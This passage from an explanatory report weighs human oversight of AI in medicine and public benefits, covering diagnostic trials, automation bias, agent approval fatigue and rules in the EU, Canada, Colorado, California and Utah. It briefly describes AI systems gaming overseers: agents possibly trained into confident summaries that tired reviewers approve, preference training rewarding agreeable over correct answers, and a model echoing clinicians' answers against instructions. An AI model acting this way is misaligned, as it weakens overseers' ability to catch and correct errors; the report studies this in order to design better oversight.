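Later studies gave doctors more structured help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants difficult kidney cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-5. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*,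 Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease before and after seeing an AI's answer.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General written cases | 75% | 87% | 82% to 85% |
| Kidney cases | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Skin-disease questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

The scores aren't comparable between rows, because the first row grades reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. In that trial, the gap between the AI and the doctors using it could be due to chance. The trial's abstract gives the AI's score as 90% instead of 87%. The AI's score in the last row follows from the study's counts of who was right on each question.

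In the kidney trial, doctors mainly erred by relying on the AI too little. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they initially got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Wrong suggestions led them to abandon just one of 69 correct answers. The physicians in Pakistan who received planted errors relied on the AI too much, so a hospital can't assume that its doctors will err in only one direction.

A study of ear images shows how hard it is to know which AI suggestions to reject. According to *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first disagreed with the AI on 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of those, and 96% of the resulting diagnoses were right. When they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time. Otology professors did somewhat better, but they were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

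These results come from prepared written cases, which give the AI the symptoms and test results that a doctor would have to get from a patient. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that such cases can't show whether AI could replace doctors. They cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only two suitable studies of diagnostic accuracy, too few to establish whether AI helped.

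### Where people still add accuracy

A person using AI can improve one kind of accuracy while making another worse. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a dangerous folding of the bowel on children's X-rays. The AI alone had a sensitivity and specificity of both 81.7%. Radiologists using it had a specificity of 93% but a sensitivity of only 47.6%. Among 100 children with the condition and 100 without, they would raise 11 fewer false alarms than the AI but miss 34 more cases. The missed cases outweigh the avoided false alarms because the condition needs urgent treatment.

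Experts also catch some of the software's errors, which they could not do if they always followed it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study in Singapore, consultant radiologists were right in 145 of the 319 readings where they disagreed with the AI, and junior residents in 278 of 838. The consultants would have been more accurate overall if they had always accepted the AI's answer, but they would have missed the cancer in 66 readings where they had found one and the AI had not.

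In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, researchers averaged the AI's probability with a senior clinician's confidence. The result was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 97% for the AI and 96.8% for the clinicians. With 100 test cases, the gain over the AI is about one case.

Outside medicine, the Dane County bail study made the same three-way comparison, and the judge did better than the algorithm's recommendation alone. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, most professionals would have done better by always following the AI, though the test favoured the AI. The fake hotel review study is the closest of these comparisons to content moderation, and in it adding a person made the results less accurate than the AI alone. Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes compares its AI with human moderators but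 doesn't show how moderators perform when they use the AI.

### Dividing the cases

If people struggle to judge the AI's answers, another option is to stop asking them to. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician at Scripps Research, proposed this for radiology in July 2025. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three arrangements:

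- **AI first:** the AI prepares background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** the AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and they share the rest.

Only case allocation lets the AI decide cases. Some of Rajpurkar's reasons for suggesting it come from an experiment with 227 radiologists, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one standard measure, yet showing them its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The AI's advice helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, but it did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar therefore suggested giving the AI the cases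 where it is confident and giving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

CoDoC, a deferral system, makes a similar division. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis it had higher specificity and needed fewer human readings than people working without AI. The Spanish screening trial showed a drawback of this approach, because the exams that its AI strategy left unread contained 11 cancers that radiologists had found.

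A person and an AI can also judge each case before seeing each other's opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) studied a version of this in which a person then approved the final choice. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, it did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the people were no better than chance. This method takes more human time than case allocation, but every case still gets a human opinion that the AI hasn't influenced.

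### Rare diseases, shared errors and liability

Good average accuracy can hide poor performance on unusual cases. *Radiologist burnout* notes that AI struggles with poor-quality images, atypical patterns and rare lesions. Tests may not reveal this. A disease that affects one patient in 5,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing in a random test set of 2,000 patients. If the AI classes such a patient's scan as clearly normal, no radiologist sees it under case allocation.

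*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, concludes that doctors shouldn't rule out a serious finding based only on an AI's all-clear. An all-clear can look reliable just because disease is rare. The review covered only one randomised trial, and none of its studies measured whether patients did better. AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that the American College of Radiology and RSNA, the radiology society that published the proposal by Rajpurkar and Topol, had earlier told the FDA that research had not shown how to ensure that autonomous AI works across different hospitals.

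Checking each case twice is no complete solution either, because a clinician and an AI may fail on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure this overlap before adopting a model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the hospital would compare both with the correct answer. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the result is:

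| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong on 95 cases and the AI on 75. They are both wrong on 15, roughly twice the seven or so expected if their errors were unrelated. A hospital that multiplied the two error rates would therefore overestimate the benefit of a second opinion. The second opinion would still be valuable, because the two give different answers on at least 140 cases, and a third person who settled those correctly could cut the errors from the AI's 75 to 15.

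Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. A hospital would need a very large audit to apply that test, because even a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The overlap can also grow once the two work together. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the clinician's answer, but it didn't always do so. Amoei and colleagues report that, in a sample of 58 cases, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. Having the clinician decide first protects the clinician's judgment, but the software must also hide the clinician's answer from the model until the model has given its own.

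Dividing cases also leaves open who is liable for a missed diagnosis. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer. A radiologist who never received a scan is hard to blame for misreading it, so a patient might have to sue the hospital or the manufacturer.

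If radiologists must sign everything, the opposite problem arises. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) describe a possible future in which a large remote workforce checks large numbers of AI reports for modest pay. They ask what should happen when the AI makes an error that the person signing could not reasonably have caught. Juries may take such limits into account. AJMC (2026), a medical publication, describes research in which mock jurors were less likely to side with the patient after learning how often the AI made errors.

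### When AI also chooses the evidence

Dividing roles is harder when a single output covers several stages of a decision. The AI system that Chanda and colleagues built, CORA, shows how this happens:

1. It searches a database of guidelines, textbooks and case reports.
2. It judges whether it has found enough evidence and, if not, searches again.
3. It writes an answer with links to the sources it used.

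When an AI chooses sources and answers a doctor's question, it both directs the doctor's attention and makes a recommendation. A rule that allowed directing attention but restricted recommendations would have to separate the choice of sources from the answer. Drafts of radiology reports raise the same difficulty, because the findings they mention determine what the radiologist checks.

When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one of the sources CORA cited supported its answer, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they saw no support. But apparent support also made CORA's mistakes more persuasive. Among physicians who had started with the right answer when CORA was wrong, 23 of the 25 who saw no supporting source kept their answer, but only 8 of the 23 who saw one did.

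Those are small numbers, and the researchers didn't randomly assign good or bad citations, so some questions may have had both persuasive sources and difficult answers. Still, the finding casts doubt on a common safeguard. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software depends on whether a doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. If the software chose the sources, a doctor can read all of them and never learn about one that contradicts the recommendation.

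Summaries have the same weakness. Suppose a patient's file contains 400 notes and an AI summarises them in ten statements before recommending a drug. A doctor checks all ten against the notes and finds them accurate. But the summary left out the patient's bad reaction to that drug eight years ago, so the doctor approves the drug. The missing note is like an unflagged case, except that the doctor may believe they have reviewed the whole file. To catch such omissions, someone has to search the file separately or read a random sample of what the summary left out.

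A list of options can narrow a decision too. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online doctor's visits in which an AI proposed possible diagnoses. Clinicians chose one from its list 84% of the time. Because they saw the list before deciding, we can't tell from their agreement whether the list was very good or they had stopped looking beyond it.

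The AI may also shape a decision before anyone lists the options. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that a system can turn a person's need into a predicted cost, or their merit into a score. A reviewer can then check whether the score is correct without asking whether it measures the right thing.

### Approving the actions of agents

AI agents carry out many steps towards a goal, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and they often ask a person to approve some of these steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that this kind of oversight weakens the abilities it requires.

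They argue that a person trying to get a job done must also check the agent's plan, its choice of tools and the possible consequences of each step, and that the agent produces this material faster than anyone can read it. After approving many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they would need to spot a serious mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

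Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent could also get worse. If its developer treats approvals as a sign of success, training may reward confident summaries and simple plans that tired people approve quickly. Those summaries would make the next mistake harder to notice.

They answer three opposing views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.
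- **Better tools will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. No interface can replace breaks, practice without AI, or a workplace that rewards careful checking.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones.

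Approval fatigue is better supported than lasting loss of skill. Fatigue comes from too much checking, and a company can reduce it by making the agent ask less often or present related actions together. Evidence on lost skill is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. Much of the evidence in the paper comes from people using AI for tasks other than overseeing agents, or describing their own experience, so it doesn't establish how quickly people get worse at oversight.

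Hospital records provide a more direct measure of how approval changes over time, though for a diagnostic program rather than an agent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year they used it, and 12% by the second. Reading times and death rates stayed roughly the same.

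Like other override rates, this one can't show whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had begun to defer to it. Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to help tell learning apart from deference. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge staff performance.

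### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Human review may still be justified even if it stops improving accuracy. A defendant might reasonably want a judge to consider a sentence even if software would make fewer mistakes. But anyone who defends review on such grounds should acknowledge any mistakes it adds. In the earlier example of a reviewer who raised a system's error rate from 1% to 2.5%, checking all 10,000 answers added about 150 mistakes.

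Review can serve other purposes, such as accountability, without a person checking every case. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to name people who can pause a model and who must order a new audit after a major update. Holding those people responsible for the decision to use the model may be fairer than blaming a doctor who had two minutes to approve its output.

Appeals also let the person affected supply facts that the software never had. Those facts give the reviewer an advantage over the AI, but only if the reviewer has the time and authority to change the result. Ji argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the professional using the AI and too little on whether the person affected can understand and challenge the decision. Appeals don't help people who don't know that a decision was wrong or can't face contesting it.

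Reviewers can also find faults that affect many cases, such as the incorrect data that distorted scores at the Allegheny County hotline. Checking a random sample is often enough to find such faults, but if a fault is limited to one language or one hospital, reviewers need a sample from that group. They must also know enough to recognise the fault without the AI's help.

None of these reasons justifies keeping a reviewer who has no real influence. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a flawed system seem safe without showing what the human does. They also point out that some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, so adding a person who approves everything could make a decision harder to challenge without improving it. The SCHUFA ruling reduces that risk in the EU.

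## Rules that grade how much AI may do alone

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by what it is for, and human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A company therefore can't take a system out of that class just by adding a person who approves its output. Canada, Colorado and California use different criteria, so the same software can face strict duties in one place and none in another.

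In a hypothetical benefits office that receives 10,000 claims a month, software ranks the claims by how likely they are to contain an error or fraud. Staff check the 1,000 highest-ranked claims and decide whether to pay them, and the office pays the other 9,000 unchecked. The software determines who faces questions and delay, and which claims skip human review, even though only staff refuse claims.

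### The EU's exemption for minor tasks

The AI Act lists the assessment of claims for essential public benefits among its high-risk uses. Under Article 6(3), a tool with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk class if it is meant to do one of the following:

- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
- Improve the result of work that a person has already finished.
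- Detect departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- Prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) read these exemptions narrowly. Software that scores or ranks material goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and software that evaluates a specific case does more than prepare for the assessment. In one example, which closely resembles the benefits office, software flags suspicious applications and a case handler then decides whether each one is fraudulent. The Commission calls this high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

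The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting which claimants will cheat counts as profiling, but returning forms with missing answers doesn't.

The draft is more lenient about summaries. A tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler can be exempt, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But the handler may still miss what the summary left out.

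Makers assess for themselves whether they qualify, but they must register the tool in an EU database, and regulators can reclassify it and impose penalties. The guidelines aren't binding, but in *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect them to influence regulators.

If the tool is high-risk, Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that match its risks and degree of autonomy. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. At the benefits office, a caseworker could therefore ignore a high rank. But ignoring a rank doesn't catch mistakes among the 9,000 unflagged claims, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum number of those claims that staff must read.

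These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. The European Commission says they will apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government grades automated decisions by how much they could affect people and for how long. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four levels:

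| Level | Likely impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department can't avoid the directive by having an officer make the final decision. The directive covers scores, recommendations, and triage that uses machine-defined criteria, but not triage by simple legal rules, such as age or province.

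A real Canadian tool resembles the one in the benefits office. New information about claimants leads to about 300,000 recalculations of unemployment benefits each year. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise a benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no change" cases and send officers the others first.

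The department put this tool in Level I and called it partial automation that supports an officer. But no officer is involved in most "no change" cases. Staff make random spot checks, and an officer will recalculate a benefit if the claimant asks about it. Level I doesn't require the department to tell claimants about the software, though, so someone who is owed money may have no reason to ask.

According to Employment and Social Development Canada, the model is 90% accurate at identifying "no change" cases. This could mean that 90% of the cases it labels "no change" need no change, so if the department closed 100,000 such cases, 10,000 people would have the wrong benefit, some too low and some too high. Or it could mean that the model identifies 90% of the cases that need no change, in which case the figure wouldn't measure how many cases were wrongly closed.

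Departments determine the level by answering 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers can be poorly supported. The department gave the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to justify each of its low scores for lasting effects, effects on rights and effects on dignity. That paragraph doesn't support a Level I rating for this tool, though the rating may still be right.

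### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to regulate AI that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people. A factor was substantial if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome. The state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

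The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considers this more precise than the old test, which required only that an output could change a decision. It may also be harder to prove that an output did change a decision, because a caseworker can always say that the decision would have been the same without the software.

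Whether the law covers the benefits office's software depends on what the software looks for. The law excludes fraud prevention, which is high-risk in the European Commission's example. A tool that looks for honest mistakes is probably covered, although its maker could argue that it only routes files to staff. It is also unclear whether a state agency has duties under the law, because public benefits are a covered subject but the duties apply to anyone "doing business in Colorado".

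If the law applies, people must get notice that the technology is in use. After an unfavourable decision, they must get an explanation of the technology's role within 30 days. They can also ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the result, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". To enforce this demanding definition, a regulator would need records of what reviewers did.

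The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls California's privacy regulations the closest state equivalent, but their test is quite different. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. A person counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and change the decision. Businesses must comply from January 2027.

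California's regulations apply to businesses, so they don't cover a government benefits office. Suppose instead that a lender uses similar software, which approves 9,000 applications while staff decide another 1,000. The lender could avoid the rules for the 1,000 if its staff examined those applications properly, but not for the 9,000.

| Rule | Main question | Answer for the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
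| EU AI Act | What is the tool for, and does it evaluate people or cases? | High-risk, even if a person decides |
| Canadian directive | How serious and lasting is the decision's impact? | Covered, with duties that depend on the level |
| Colorado law | Does the output affect the outcome? | Excluded if it looks for fraud, probably covered if it looks for mistakes |
| California regulations | Does the tool replace a human decision? | Not covered in a public agency |

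### What Utah's first 500 patients can show

Other rules let AI do more as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes from a short list of acne treatments applied to the skin. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample.

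The same arithmetic that applies to audits of unflagged cases shows what these numbers can detect:

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one among 100 patients | Chance of at least one among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If the physician finds none among 500, the limit falls to 0.6%. These limits assume the physician notices every error. If automation bias causes the physician to miss half of them, the 500-patient limit doubles to 1.2%.

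The pilot could also miss a problem that affects only a few patients. If 2% of patients have a condition that makes one of the drugs unsafe, the first 500 would include about ten of them. Even if the AI handled all ten correctly, its error rate for such patients could be as high as 26%. Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, and 500 patients spread evenly over 200 drugs would provide only two or three cases per drug.

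The weekly sample matters most if the AI gets worse after an update or starts being used for different patients. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If the error rate rises to 2%, the physician would take three weeks, on average, to find the first error, and by then about 60 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

For acne creams, this may be acceptable, because patients can usually stop using one that irritates their skin. The same 500 patients would be weak evidence for letting AI prescribe a drug that could cause a fatal reaction in one patient in 1,000. Any such scheme also needs a pass mark for moving to the next stage. If the AI could pass with two errors among 500 patients, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.3%. The scheme should also specify which results would send the AI back to an earlier stage.

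### Levels for cars and agents

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the software drives in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car can reach a safe stop without a driver's help, but only within set limits, such as one city. Level 5 has no such limits.

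The levels describe how driving is divided between the system and the driver, not how safe the car is. A bad Level 4 system can be more dangerous than a good Level 2 system with an attentive driver. Level 3 is particularly awkward because the driver may stop paying attention and then have to take over quickly. In the laboratory experiments, automation hurt performance most in this situation.

Each level in this scheme applies only under stated conditions, and this is the scheme's most useful feature for other fields. ChestLink resembles a Level 4 system because it works alone, but only on adult chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. A hospital would need new evidence to start using it in an emergency department, even though the software and its level would be the same.

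For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a scale based on the user's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). It has five levels:

1. **Operator:** the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the two share the planning and the work.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent asks only about risky steps or ones specified in advance.
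5. **Observer:** the user can watch and stop the agent.

They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a developer can give a very capable agent a low level of autonomy. This is helpful because a company can't justify less supervision just by saying its model has improved.

However, the scale describes the agent's user, who is often not the person affected. A caseworker who uses an agent to check benefit claims may be an approver, but the claimant has no place on the scale. The level also doesn't indicate how much damage the agent could do. An agent that drafts letters and one that stops payments could both be at Level 4. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests specifying instead which data an agent may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what actions it may take.

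Agents also make it easier to split a decision into steps that look harmless. One agent could collect a claimant's records, another rank the claim and a third draft the refusal. Under the European Commission's draft, linked parts that together influence a decision count as one system, so the maker couldn't claim an exemption for each part.

### The case for the line and Ben Green's objection

A rule that allows AI to direct attention but not to decide outcomes has practical advantages over these schemes. A regulator can usually tell from a product's design whether it issues a report or only drafts one, without waiting for data from clinics. The rule also keeps a person answerable for the result, and a small office can follow it without hiring a statistician.

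Ben Green, a co-author of the bail experiment described earlier, objects to relying on human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from its output, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green made two main arguments against them. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong or biased. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and then blame front-line staff instead of the officials who chose the algorithms.

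Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

The first argument is strong but does not hold in every case. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and a minority of judges improved on bail recommendations. Both groups may have had information that the algorithms lacked. Supporters of oversight can therefore reply that the law should specify the conditions in which oversight works. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe four such conditions in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*: the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions and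 the motivation to do the job well.

Their own workshops show how easily a task can fail to meet these conditions. They gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or focusing on borderline grades. The study was small and didn't test which approach caught the most errors.

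Written standards may not be enough either. The UK's privacy regulator has guidance on meaningful human involvement, but in a draft assessment from May it noted evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently (ICO, 2026). That supports Green's demand that agencies test oversight before they rely on it.

Green's alternative has drawbacks too. Public approval of every algorithm would take time, and delays in paying claims also harm people. Agencies could also give vague assurances in the required justifications, as the Canadian department did in its questionnaire. A reasonable compromise would require full public review for decisions with serious effects and a published test of oversight for the others. This would keep a responsible person in place without assuming that they catch errors.

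### Other ways to set the grade

How strict a grade an algorithm deserves can also depend on what happens to the cases nobody checks. Suppose that 400 of the benefits office's 10,000 claims contain errors, and that 240 of these are among the 1,000 that staff check. If the office pays the other 9,000, it makes 160 wrong payments. If it holds them until staff can check them, 8,840 people with correct claims have to wait, and the backlog grows by 9,000 a month. Holding the claims is much worse for claimants, although the software and its ranking are the same. A rule based on the default outcome would treat the two arrangements differently, while the attention-decision line would treat them the same.

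Canada's criterion of reversibility is sensible but harder to apply than it looks. An office can pay missing benefits later, but it can't undo an eviction in the meantime. An error can also be reversed only if someone discovers it. A person who knows the office refused their claim can appeal, but a Canadian claimant whose recalculation the software closed without telling them may never learn of the mistake. A regulator could therefore refuse to count a decision as reversible unless the office tells the person affected.

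A third criterion is how much harm each kind of error does. This is the reasoning behind the insurance laws that let software approve treatment but not deny it. At the benefits office, staff check 760 correct claims to find the 240 with errors. If they catch all 240 but wrongly refuse 5% of the correct ones, 38 people lose money they are owed. If one wrongful refusal is as bad as ten wrong payments, those refusals do as much harm as 380 wrong payments. The checks prevent only 240, so they do more harm than good. Choosing the ratio is a political judgment, though, and agencies may be reluctant to publish theirs.

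Regulators could also base the grade on how much the software actually influences people. The office could measure this, as with credit scores, by hiding the rank of randomly chosen claims from staff. Suppose staff refuse 10% of claims when they can't see the rank and 14% of similar claims when they can. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 1,000 claims in each group, or two months of the office's checks. A small office might need years. The test also measures only how seeing a rank affects a caseworker's decision, so it can't reveal mistakes among claims that no caseworker sees.

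Audits can find those mistakes. A regulator could let the office leave 9,000 claims unchecked if staff read a random 300 of them each month and found no more than ten errors. At the current error rate, staff would find about five and would exceed the limit by chance in only about 2% of months. If the error rate doubled, they would exceed the limit in about half of all months, so the office would probably notice within two months. The Canadian department already makes random spot checks, but its assessment doesn't specify how many it makes or how many errors would lead the department to stop closing cases automatically.
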